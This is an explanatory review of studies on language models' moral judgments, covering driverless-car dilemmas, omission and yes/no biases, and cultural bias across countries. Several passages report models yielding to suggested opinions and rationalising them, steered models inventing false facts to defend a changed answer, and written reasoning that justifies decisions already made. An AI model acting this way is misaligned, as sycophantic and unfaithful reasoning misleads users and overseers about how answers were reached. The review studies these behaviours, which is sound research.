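The finding that GPT-4o yields more to suggestions when it reasons doesn't depend on the labels. Kim and Flanigan also read 250 examples of moral reasoning in which a model had yielded, and in 82% of them the suggestion had already distorted the reasoning itself. Longer reasoning gives a model more room to justify what it has just been told. If a prompt mentions what most people think, the model may therefore repeat and justify that opinion instead of giving the consensus it learned in training.

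### Correcting an error or leaving the common view

Some people expect step-by-step reasoning to correct errors in a model's stored judgment, while others worry that it takes the model away from the common view. On the bat-and-ball problem it does both, because the common answer is wrong, as we can check with arithmetic. Moral questions rarely have an independent check like this, and if we judge answers only by whether they match the majority's, we have to count every departure as a mistake.

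Consistency is a partial test of whether reasoning corrects mistakes, since a verdict shouldn't depend on a detail that makes no moral difference. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, varying details such as a person's nationality or religion. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave conflicting verdicts on three of the ten when it answered immediately and on one when it reasoned. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two to one, and the other two models stayed at one each. This is the best evidence here that reasoning corrects mistakes, but the total drop is only four conflicts across five models, and some of the details, such as a criminal record, could be morally relevant.

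The kidney choices are the clearest case of models differing from the common human view. The models' choices are wrong as predictions of what most people would choose, but they may not be wrong as advice. Nearly a third of the human participants chose to decide at random, and Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus that a patient's past behaviour should count.

Neither claim holds in general. On short, familiar cases, reasoning changes few verdicts, so it can't fix or introduce many errors. When it does change an answer, whether the change is an improvement depends on the question. None of these studies compared people's quick and considered judgments on the same moral items. If people also change their minds when they think for longer, a model's reasoned answers might match their considered judgments better than a comparison with quick survey answers suggests.

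### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Reasoning can look like an explanation without being faithful, because models learn to write plausible text and can produce a plausible argument for an answer they have already reached. People also justify verdicts they have already reached, as Haidt's participants did.

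In one of Cox and colleagues' steering experiments, a model had correctly judged a sentence about sports to be implausible. When steered towards "yes", it falsely stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to defend the opposite answer. In other cases, the model stated only true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in reasoning models that choose whether to use a tool such as a search engine. They could often detect the choice before the reasoning started. Steering reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, and the models then often rationalised the new choice in their reasoning.

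Both teams altered the models artificially, so their experiments show that reasoning can come after a decision, but not how often it does. When Cox and colleagues steered a model trained to reason, its answers rarely changed. They also ran a gentler test, replacing the reasoning with three dots, which changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a misleading argument changed many more, and on one task it changed over half of every model's answers. A model may therefore be influenced by its reasoning even when it doesn't need it to reach an answer.

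Chen and colleagues' swaps point to the same distinction. The reasoning text almost completely determined which answer came first, so it had an effect. But on the dataset with the 99% figure, the first 70% of the text accounted for only 18% of the variation, and the first 90% accounted for 65%. Such texts often end by stating a conclusion, and much of their influence may come from the model repeating it. The earlier sentences could be how the model reached that conclusion, or they could lead up to an answer it already favored.

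Models can produce moral explanations especially easily without relying on them, because their training text is full of such explanations. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models defended crude choices with sophisticated moral principles, and suggests that assistant training teaches the style of mature moral argument. Madur's results fit this, since all five models changed the framework they named more often than they changed their verdict. Users may also not see the full reasoning, and Madur received only summaries of it for Claude and GPT-5.5.

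This affects how to read the kidney study. Hosseini and colleagues examined the reasoning of models that held the patient highly responsible but still chose at random. Most of the reasoning mentioned his responsibility and then set it aside on grounds of fairness. They take this as evidence that the models deliberately kept blame out of the decision. But the appeal to fairness could equally be a justification for a choice the models would have made anyway, and models without reasoning also mostly chose at random. Testing which explanation is right would require deleting the appeal to fairness from the reasoning and checking whether the model then gave the kidney to the other patient.

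## Life-and-death dilemmas: exaggerated preferences and effects of phrasing

Researchers who compare how people and language models decide life-and-death dilemmas use the word "bias" for several different results. Suppose a harmful act would save more people than it kills, and 60% of people still say it is better to do nothing. A model that prefers doing nothing in 60% of its answers reproduces a human bias, and one that does so in 95% exaggerates it. If a model reverses its decision when "Should I act?" becomes "Should I refrain?", and people don't, it has a bias that people don't share.

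An accurate record of common judgment has to include people's biases, so a model fails as a record only where it enlarges a bias or adds one that people lack. Someone who wants good moral advice might object to all of these biases, including the ones people share.

### Whom a driverless car should spare

The largest collection of human choices for comparison comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about driverless cars whose brakes have failed. Participants from 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions about whom the car should spare. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) put similar dilemmas to four language models, and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the comparison to 52 models.

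In one dilemma, the car can drive on and kill three elderly people who are crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The model has to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". One answer doesn't show which difference mattered, because the groups differ in age, in whether they obeyed the law and in whether they are inside the car. The researchers therefore generated thousands of dilemmas in which nine attributes vary, and estimated the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each one. For age, they compared how often each group survives:

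AMCE(age) = P(younger group spared) − P(older group spared)

If the younger group survives in 75 of 100 such dilemmas and the older group in 25, the AMCE is 0.5, about the same as for people. An AMCE of 0 means age makes no difference, and a negative AMCE means the respondent favors the old. As long as the other attributes vary independently of age, their effects average out.

The table gives the approximate AMCEs that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report for people and for the GPT-4 versions of 2023 and early 2024.

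| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| The larger group | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| People who obey the law | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fit people over overweight people | 0.2 | -0.1 |

GPT-4 showed five of these preferences, but much more strongly than people did. In choices between humans and pets, an AMCE of 0.6 means that humans survive 80 times out of 100, and an AMCE of 0.9 means that they survive 95 times. Other models differed more from people. Claude 3 Opus, for example, favored passengers over pedestrians (-0.4) and less fit people over fit ones (-0.5).

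Part of the exaggeration may come from comparing one respondent with a crowd. If 80% of people always save the human and 20% always save the pet, the AMCE for the whole population is 0.6, although each person's AMCE is 1 or -1. A model that always saves the human looks extreme next to the average, but it behaves like most of the individuals. Such a comparison can't explain a reversed preference, such as the one about fitness.

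### Distance from people, and the effect of size

To summarise all nine attributes in one number, bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated the Euclidean distance between a model's AMCEs and people's:

D = √Σᵢ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is the model's AMCE for attribute i and hᵢ is the human AMCE, averaged over countries whose preferences differ. The closest model, GPT-4 from January 2024, had a distance of 0.6, the same as a model that was off by 0.2 on every attribute (√(9 × 0.04) = 0.6). The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, but open models with more than 10 billion parameters also had a median of 0.9.

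A respondent who tossed a coin would have an AMCE of 0 for every attribute, which is a distance of about 1.1 to 1.2 from the human values that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report. About half of the open models did no better than that. But, as in the bag-fee example, a model that exactly doubled every human value would be just as far from those values as the coin-tosser, so the distance can't distinguish a model with no preferences from one with exaggerated human ones.

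Larger models came closer to people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters, and found that distance falls with size S roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large would be about 21% closer to people (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79), and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reason before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models. After Takemoto accounted for size, newer models were no closer to people than older ones, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period for detecting a trend.

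### When the label decides

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the program that generated the first study's dilemmas had not balanced the order of the options. In 6,385 of 8,456 dilemmas about age, "Case 1" was the choice that spared the older group. A respondent who ignored the text and always answered "Case 1" would spare the older group 76% of the time and get an AMCE of about -0.5, and so would seem to prefer the old as strongly as people prefer the young.

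Some small models choose the same label almost every time. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, one version of OLMo chose "Case 2" 99% of the time, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B divided its answers almost evenly between the labels. The 52-model comparison generated its dilemmas by the first study's method, so its figures for any model that favors one label are unreliable. The 2026 study also built on that framework. Some of the effect of size may therefore come from larger models no longer favoring one label, rather than from any change in what they know about people's preferences.

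Oh and Demberg then made changes to the prompt that should not matter. They replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", swapped the options, or changed the punctuation between the instructions and the dilemma. They tested four open models on 16 formulations of each dilemma. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 for only 12.6% of the dilemmas, Llama 3 8B did so for 1.3%, and the two smaller models almost never did.

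Requiring the same answer under all 16 formulations is a severe test. A model that gave its usual answer 88% of the time, independently for each formulation, would pass on about 13% of dilemmas (0.88¹⁶). Even when the choice was between killing pedestrians and killing nobody, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 94% to 99% correct but was right under all 16 formulations only 64.5% of the time.

The results for single attributes are more informative about what the model has learned. To get them, Oh and Demberg selected dilemmas in which the groups differed in only one attribute and compared the answers to three prompts at a time. They counted an answer as changed unless all three answers were the same.

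| Attribute | Human AMCE | Llama 3.1 70B, answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 0.6 | 16% |
| Larger or smaller group | 0.6 | 22% |
| Young or old | 0.5 | 59% |
| High or low status | 0.3 | 45% |
| Fit or overweight | 0.2 | 59% |
| Women or men | 0.1 | 70% |

Oh and Demberg treat inconsistency rates near 50% as a sign of guessing, but three guesses all agree only a quarter of the time, so guessing would give a rate of 75%. By that standard, the model was close to guessing about gender and fairly consistent about species. Apart from age, it was most consistent where people's preferences are strongest. One unusual format also caused much of the inconsistency. Printing "Case 2" above "Case 1" changed 54% of the answers about species, while swapping the contents of the two cases changed only 4%.

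Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". This is right for small models and for specific preferences, such as favoring the fit or the old. Even GPT-4's preferences in the balanced dilemmas differed substantially from those in the first study. But Llama 3.1 70B's preferences for saving humans and larger groups mostly persisted when the dilemmas were reworded. Oh and Demberg also did not test GPT-4, the model whose judgments had been closest to people's, on the 16 formulations.

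### Doing nothing and saying "no"

The Moral Machine dilemmas are unrealistic, since few people will ever choose whom a car should kill. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) instead uses dilemmas adapted from history and earlier research to study omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting.

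In their first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes 13 of these as moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices or allow an assisted suicide. The other nine were choices between self-interest and the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. On those nine, the models were more altruistic than people.

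In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Both kinds of dilemma are needed because a respondent who won't lie and one who won't act give the same answer when the action is a lie. Their answers differ only when doing nothing would break the rule.

The model may also appear to prefer inaction because it tends to answer "no". Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague is falsifying records and asks for advice.

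| Respondent | "Should I report her?" | "Should I keep quiet?" |
|---|---|---|
| Favors reporting | yes | no |
| Favors doing nothing | no | yes |
| Leans towards "no" | no | no |

The answers in the last row contradict each other, because the first "no" means the nurse should stay silent and the second means the nurse should make a report, and the nurse can't do both. A researcher who asked only the first question would record the last two respondents as both favoring inaction.

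Asking both questions lets us separate the bias toward inaction from the bias toward answering "no". Suppose a model answers "yes" to the first question 20% of the time and "no" to the second 70% of the time. Both answers recommend a report, so the model recommends one 45% of the time on average. Half of the 50-point gap between the wordings, 25 points, is due to the bias toward "no". If people recommend a report 60% of the time under either wording, the model's bias toward inaction is 15 points stronger than theirs. Using the first question alone, we would have estimated this difference at 40 points.

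The second study by Cheung and colleagues used reworded dilemmas of this kind with 474 new participants (the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives 490). The stronger omission bias appeared again. Most models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. The preprint names GPT-4o as an exception. People showed no such tendency, which is why Cheung told 404 Media that the result was surprising.

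A third study, with 491 people, used everyday disputes from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, such as whether to help a roommate. Cheung and colleagues again found both biases in the models, but Dolan reports that the participants showed neither. If so, the models exaggerate a human preference for inaction in life-and-death dilemmas, and in everyday ones they have a preference for inaction that people don't share.

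### Is assistant training the source?

The team's last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Centaur had also received further training, so further training alone can't explain the biases. Maier, one of the three researchers, told Dolan that they came from training the model to behave as the company and its users think a good chatbot should.

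This could plausibly happen because people who rate a chatbot's answers see one question at a time, though the study didn't test that explanation. They may reward a cautious "no" to "Should I report her?" and another to "Should I keep quiet?" without noticing that the two answers conflict.

The evidence comes from one model family and doesn't identify which part of assistant training is responsible. A base model could also look unbiased because it answers nearly at random. It would then answer "yes" and "no" equally often under either wording and choose to act about half the time. To rule this out, a comparison has to show that the base model's answers vary across dilemmas in roughly the way people's do.

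### A lean towards "no" outside morality

People have a well-known tendency to lean the opposite way, called acquiescence, in which they agree with survey items regardless of their content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it with questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, which would mean the lean is not specific to moral questions.

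Braun's own counts don't support a general lean towards "no". Each model answered 3,394 English questions in the form "Do you agree that…?" and again in the form "Do you disagree that…?". A consistent model would answer "no" to exactly one question in each pair, and so half the time overall. GPT-4o answered "no" 51% of the time, but the other four models did so only 35% to 40% of the time, so they leaned towards "yes", as people do. Braun had instead compared the number of "no" answers in the "disagree" version with the number of times the model chose the *opposite* answer when the prompt named both options. The lean towards "no" in the moral dilemmas may therefore be specific to moral questions, or to the models and wordings that Cheung and colleagues used.

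### Newer models

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some at several levels of reasoning, on the dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues. In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Huang measured how often a model chose this option when "yes" stood for it and when "no" did, then subtracted the second rate from the first. The result is 0 for a consistent model, -1 for one that always says "no" and 1 for one that always says "yes".

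The strongest lean was in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, when it answered without reasoning. It scored -0.91 when the instructions ended "yes or no". This figure mixes a preference for a word with a preference for a place, because "no" is also the last option printed. Huang therefore repeated the questions with "no or yes", for which the published figures imply a score of -0.49. The average of the two scores is the effect of the word and half of their difference is the effect of the position:

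word = (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70

position = (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21

Most of Sonnet 4.5's bias was a preference for the word "no", and the rest was a preference for whichever answer came last. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar pattern, with a total of -0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5 scored slightly above zero, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored -0.08, which is compatible with no bias. The bias of the 2024 models therefore persists in only some recent models. Written reasoning reduced it where it was large, moving Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero.

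A model can score near zero and still be biased. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, GPT-5.6 Luna tended to give whichever letter stood for the affirmative answer (0.42 on the same scale), a bias that had not shown up in the ordinary test. The effect seems to depend on the wording, though, because the 0.42 came from questions that exchanged only the verbs "approve" and "oppose". When Huang exchanged the whole question, in the style of Cheung and colleagues, the effect shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

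Huang also found that phrasing matters most where a model is undecided. To measure this, Huang had each model rate both options on numerical scales, which gives a stance θ from -1 to 1, and fitted a curve to its yes-or-no answers:

P(chooses the option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here m is the pull of the phrasing, added under one wording and subtracted under the other, and s is how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), it chooses the option 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. If it clearly favors the option (θ = 0.8), the rates are 99% and 95%. A badly phrased question can therefore determine the answer when a model has no firm view, but has little effect otherwise.

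Huang studied the effects of phrasing, so these results don't settle whether recent models still favor inaction more than people do.

### Refusals that look like verdicts

Some models don't always answer, and their non-answers can be mistaken for a moral view if responses are counted carelessly. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. When Himmelreich mentioned the problem by name and asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?", it said "yes" 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time, and otherwise refused or gave no clear answer. The low rate of "yes" answers is therefore not evidence of strong opposition to pulling the lever. When asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, the model said "yes" 99% of the time.

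Himmelreich's explanation is that the prompt asks for advice, which may set off a safety refusal. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also answered "yes" 100% of the time when the prompt described the situation in full and still asked "Should I…?". Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had answered "yes" to the same prompt 30% of the time, so the result also changed without any rewording.

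### Checking a model's verdict

The easiest check is to ask the reversed question too, as in the nurse's case, and report both the average of the two results and the gap between them. Averaging removes a lean towards "yes" or "no" but leaves any omission bias in place, because reversing the question doesn't change which option involves acting. Measuring omission bias requires pairs of dilemmas in which the same outcome follows from acting in one and from doing nothing in the other, along with people's answers to both.

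Reordering the options and changing their labels shows whether a model favors a particular position or letter. In a large set of dilemmas, each attribute should appear equally often in each position, so that a habit of choosing "Case 1" isn't mistaken for a moral preference. Refusals should be recorded separately, and repeating some questions on another day shows whether the company has changed something in the meantime.

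Another option is to drop the fixed answers. Huang had models state a decision in their own words and used a second model to classify it. The models committed to a decision in 97.5% of more than 23,000 responses, and classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored. The decisions also matched the models' own numerical ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Comparing the decisions with people's answers still requires a survey.

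To tell whether assistant training caused a bias, researchers need to compare the assistant with the base version of the same model. Developers of open models often release both versions, but the companies behind the most widely used chatbots usually don't. Outsiders can therefore detect a bias in those chatbots but can't trace it to a stage of training.

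## Moral values in 48 countries

Americans supplied the human answers in many of the comparisons so far, from the ratings of short scenarios to the common-sense statements. A model that matches these answers could have encoded a consensus that most of humanity shares, or only an American one. Psychologists have long warned that studies of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are a poor basis for claims about people in general.

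A model can make two kinds of mistake about other populations. In a hypothetical example, most people in Northland might think it is wrong for parents to read a teenager's diary, while most people in Southland see nothing wrong with it. If a user asks whether it is wrong without naming a country, the model may give Northland's answer to everyone. If the user asks what people in Southland think, the model may still answer that they disapprove. The first mistake does little harm if the model can report Southland's view correctly, because the user only has to name the country. The second is more serious, since it suggests that the model lacks the information or that the question doesn't elicit it.

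### Answers when no country is named

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, treated an OpenAI GPT model as one more country in the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults, mostly face to face in their homes. The team drew 1,000 answers to each question from the model and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

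The team also correlated GPT's answers with the average answers in each nation. Across the 49 nations for which they had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the similarity fell as that distance grew (r = -0.70). It was more strongly related to income per head and the United Nations' Human Development Index (r = 0.85 for both). GPT's answers may therefore resemble those of rich countries in general more than those of Western countries in particular, but the two are hard to separate because so many rich countries are Western.

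GPT's answers didn't exactly match those of any country. When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey to its main dimensions, GPT was an outlier from all the human populations on the third and fourth dimensions.

One of their smaller tests is relevant to questions about "most people", such as those in the common-sense study. They asked GPT for ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly listed personal traits, such as being athletic or hard-working, which is how people in WEIRD societies tend to describe themselves. People elsewhere more often mention their family and social roles. When a question is about people in general, a model's answer may therefore reflect a Western population.

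The GPT model from 2023 is long out of date, but MacAndrew (2026) reports that the results remained largely unchanged when the team repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish (*AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*).

### Estimates for a named country

Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari tested whether models do better when the question names a country (*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). They asked models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about moral values, then compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people from those countries.

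The researchers used a revised version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Atari and other colleagues had developed to study morality beyond WEIRD societies (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024). Participants rate statements from 1 to 5 on six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, gives details of the test. The team asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to answer each question ten times, which produced 103,680 responses. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. For each country and concern, the error is

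error = model's estimate − survey mean

A positive error means that the model overstates how much people there care about the concern. To summarise all six concerns, the team used the Euclidean distance between the estimated and actual averages, as in the Moral Machine studies. Here is the calculation for an invented country:

| Concern | Survey mean | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
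| Care | 4.2 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Equality | 3.4 | 3.0 | -0.4 |
| Proportionality | 3.9 | 3.8 | -0.1 |
| Loyalty | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Authority | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Purity | 3.7 | 3.1 | -0.6 |

The average error shows whether a model makes a population look more or less morally concerned than it is. Here it is only -0.15, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. The distance measures how far the model's whole profile is from the population's. It is √0.55, or 0.74, and most of it comes from purity.

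In the real data, the models overestimated the overall moral concern of Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated that of non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western nations. They underestimated equality and purity in most nations, particularly in less Westernised regions.

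A model could produce part of this pattern by predicting roughly Western priorities for everyone. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) found that purity scores in British and American samples clustered near the bottom of the scale and care scores near the top. A model that predicted low purity scores everywhere would make its largest errors where people care about purity most. But this doesn't explain why the models also overestimated some Western scores. Zewail and her colleagues compare these errors to a human habit of overestimating the good qualities of groups like one's own and underestimating those of other groups.

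Models make similar errors outside morality. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* compared models' estimates of life satisfaction with data from 64 countries. The models understated the differences between countries, and their errors were larger for countries with lower incomes and less internet access.

The cause is harder to establish. Atari told Dolan that the bias probably comes from the training text and from how companies turn models into chatbots. He also suggested that models may be more accurate about countries with a free press, such as Sweden and the Netherlands. But those countries are also rich and produce a lot of text for their size, and any of these features could explain the accuracy.

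### Who answered the questionnaire

The human data came from an online survey, and in a country where few people have internet access, the respondents may differ greatly from everyone else. The team reweighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes, but this can't correct for differences in education or wealth within those groups.

Suppose graduates in a country give purity an average score of 3 and everyone else gives it 4. If graduates make up 10% of the population, the true average is 3.9. If they make up 80% of the online sample, the sample average is 3.2. Reweighting by age and sex won't change this if graduates are equally common in every age group and in both sexes. A model that estimates 3.2 appears perfect although it is 0.7 too low for the country, and a model that estimates 3.9 appears to be 0.7 too high.

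If people without internet access care more about purity than people with it, the models underestimated purity by more than the study reports, and if they care less, by less. Online samples are also less representative in poorer countries, so the gap between errors for Western and non-Western countries is less certain than the sample of 90,802 people might suggest.

Populations may also differ in acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. Where it is strong, all six averages rise, and a model that doesn't allow for this will seem to underestimate people's moral concern. This could affect the finding that models make non-Western nations look less moral than they are. Acquiescence is less likely to explain errors on particular concerns, because it should raise all six scores.

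Other tests of named countries also found errors, and the results differed greatly between models. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) used 19 moral topics from the World Values Survey in 55 countries. For most models, the researchers measured how much more probability the model assigned to a sentence such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" than to the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". These scores correlated with the survey at 0.44 for Gemma 9B, 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B and -0.33 for Llama 2 70B. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much better, but the researchers asked them for numerical ratings instead.

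The low correlations may reflect the method as much as the models' knowledge, because asking for numbers usually works better. However, GPT-4.1's numerical estimates for family life in 32 countries were also far from perfect.

Mohammadi and colleagues also coded missing answers as 0 on a 1-to-10 scale. If they included the zeros in the national averages, countries where many people declined to answer would look stricter than they are.

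### Asking in the local language

A model learns about Egypt partly from Arabic text, so asking in Arabic might bring out Egyptian views better than asking in English. Zewail and her colleagues tested this with new data from 4,666 people in nine countries, questioning both the people and the models in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. The researchers found the same pattern with a different questionnaire, based on seven forms of cooperation such as helping family and returning favours, using data from 63 countries in 29 languages.

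Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether the language alone is enough when nobody names a country. They gave the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study about how far an act can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the survey's own wording in every language, collected ten answers per question and averaged them. For countries surveyed in several languages, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the questionnaires.

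The model's answers did vary between languages, but this variation didn't reproduce the differences between countries. Its answers matched people best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The results also depended on the subject:

| Acts | People in the surveys | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cheating, bribery, fare dodging, false benefit claims | More tolerant than the model in most countries | Condemns them in nearly every language |
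| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Large differences, with more acceptance in WEIRD countries | Stays close to the range of WEIRD countries |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | Large differences among WEIRD countries and among the others | More accepting than people in non-WEIRD countries |
| Political violence | Little acceptance in any country | Often gives middling ratings, which vary more than people's |

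The paper contradicts itself about how strictly the model judged abortion, homosexuality and the other acts in that group. One passage reports that the model was stricter than people outside the WEIRD countries. But if its answers stayed close to the range of WEIRD countries, where people accept these acts more, it must have been more permissive than most other populations, which also fits the paper's discussion of the results.

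Some of the mismatch was unavoidable because Vicario and colleagues collected only one set of answers per language. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia all have the same model scores because the surveys there used only Arabic. Even a perfectly accurate average of Arabic speakers' views would be wrong about most of those countries. A user who wants to know what Moroccans think has to name Morocco, and Zewail's results suggest that even then the estimate is likely to be poor.

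### Differences inside a country

Specifying a country still doesn't account for differences among its people. Zakharin and Bates gave the revised moral questionnaire to 835 Americans and 1,659 Britons, and found that the oldest participants scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher than the youngest on a group of concerns that included loyalty, authority and purity. An accurate estimate for the average Briton could therefore be quite inaccurate for both young and old Britons.

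Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, measured such differences with more recent models. They used the European Social Survey, which in 2023 and 2024 asked 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel about their values and opinions. They put the same questions, in English and without naming a country, to ten model configurations: GPT-5.2 and 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and V4, Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two levels of reasoning. Each configuration answered every question 20 times, and the team used its most common answer.

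For a question with R possible answers, they scored the agreement between a person and a model as

A = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / R

If a person answers 4 on a five-point scale and the model answers 3, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The average over all people and questions ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 and one of the Mistral Medium configurations to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. These are some of the gaps between groups, averaged over the ten configurations:

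| Better-matched group | Worse-matched group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People least comfortable on it | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

On a question with six options, a gap of 0.090 means the models' answers were about half a step further from Bulgarians' than from Swedes' (0.090 × 6 = 0.54). The income gap is about a quarter of a step. The models also agreed more with people who had more education, did white-collar work or took an interest in politics. People on farms or in the countryside agreed with the models slightly more than city dwellers did, so the models' answers didn't simply reflect city life.

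The gaps may be larger on the most controversial subjects. Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions, mostly about controversial topics or particular institutions, because at least one model never answered them. On the remaining questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, models usually supported equal rights or refused to answer. The team suggests that these responses could explain some of the gaps between religious groups and between men and women.

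Bulgaria and Sweden could differ because their populations differ in income, education or religion. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 social characteristics. The differences between countries hardly changed, so these characteristics can't explain them. Country alone accounted for 7% to 28% of the variation in how well individuals matched a model, at least as much as all 15 characteristics together. Country and characteristics combined accounted for 28% to 43%.

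But for most models, country mattered much less on the 21 questions about personal values, such as how much someone resembles a person who values tradition. The team suggests that the wider set of questions also picks up each country's political climate and media.

### When an average matches nobody

Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest agreement scores in the Ghent study, but they also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. If people spread evenly over five options, always answering 3 scores 0.76 on average, even though four in five people chose something else. Always answering 1 scores only 0.60. Wightman and colleagues found that such habits don't explain most of the differences they saw between groups. The habits do, however, make the overall scores a poor way to rank models.

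The same thing can happen between countries. Suppose people in Northland, Southland and two other countries rate, from 0 to 10, how wrong it is for parents to read a teenager's diary. The table compares two models, one that answers 5 and one that answers exactly as Northland does.

| Country | Survey mean | Error of the model that answers 5 | Error of the model that answers 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 9 | 4 | 0 |
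| Eastland | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Westland | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Southland | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |

The model that answers 5 is at least three points away from every country, but it matches the worldwide average exactly and has a lower average error than the model that is right about Northland. A researcher who looked only at these two measures would prefer the model that answers 5, and might even report that it has captured the human consensus.

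The worldwide average also depends on whether the researcher weights countries by population. If Southland has as many inhabitants as the other three countries together and those three are equal in size, weighting by population lowers the average from 5 to about 3.7. Wightman and colleagues gave no extra weight to large countries, to stop them from dominating the results. Either choice is defensible, but it can affect how accurate a model looks.

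### Testing whether a verdict is shared

Asking a model about many countries and getting the same verdict each time isn't enough to show that they agree, because models tend to understate differences between countries. The test needs survey answers from each population:

1. Choose a question that representative samples in many countries have answered, and find the share of people who gave each answer in each country. Where the samples are large enough, do the same for age groups, religions and levels of education.
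2. Check whether the same answer has a majority everywhere, including the country or group where support for it is lowest.
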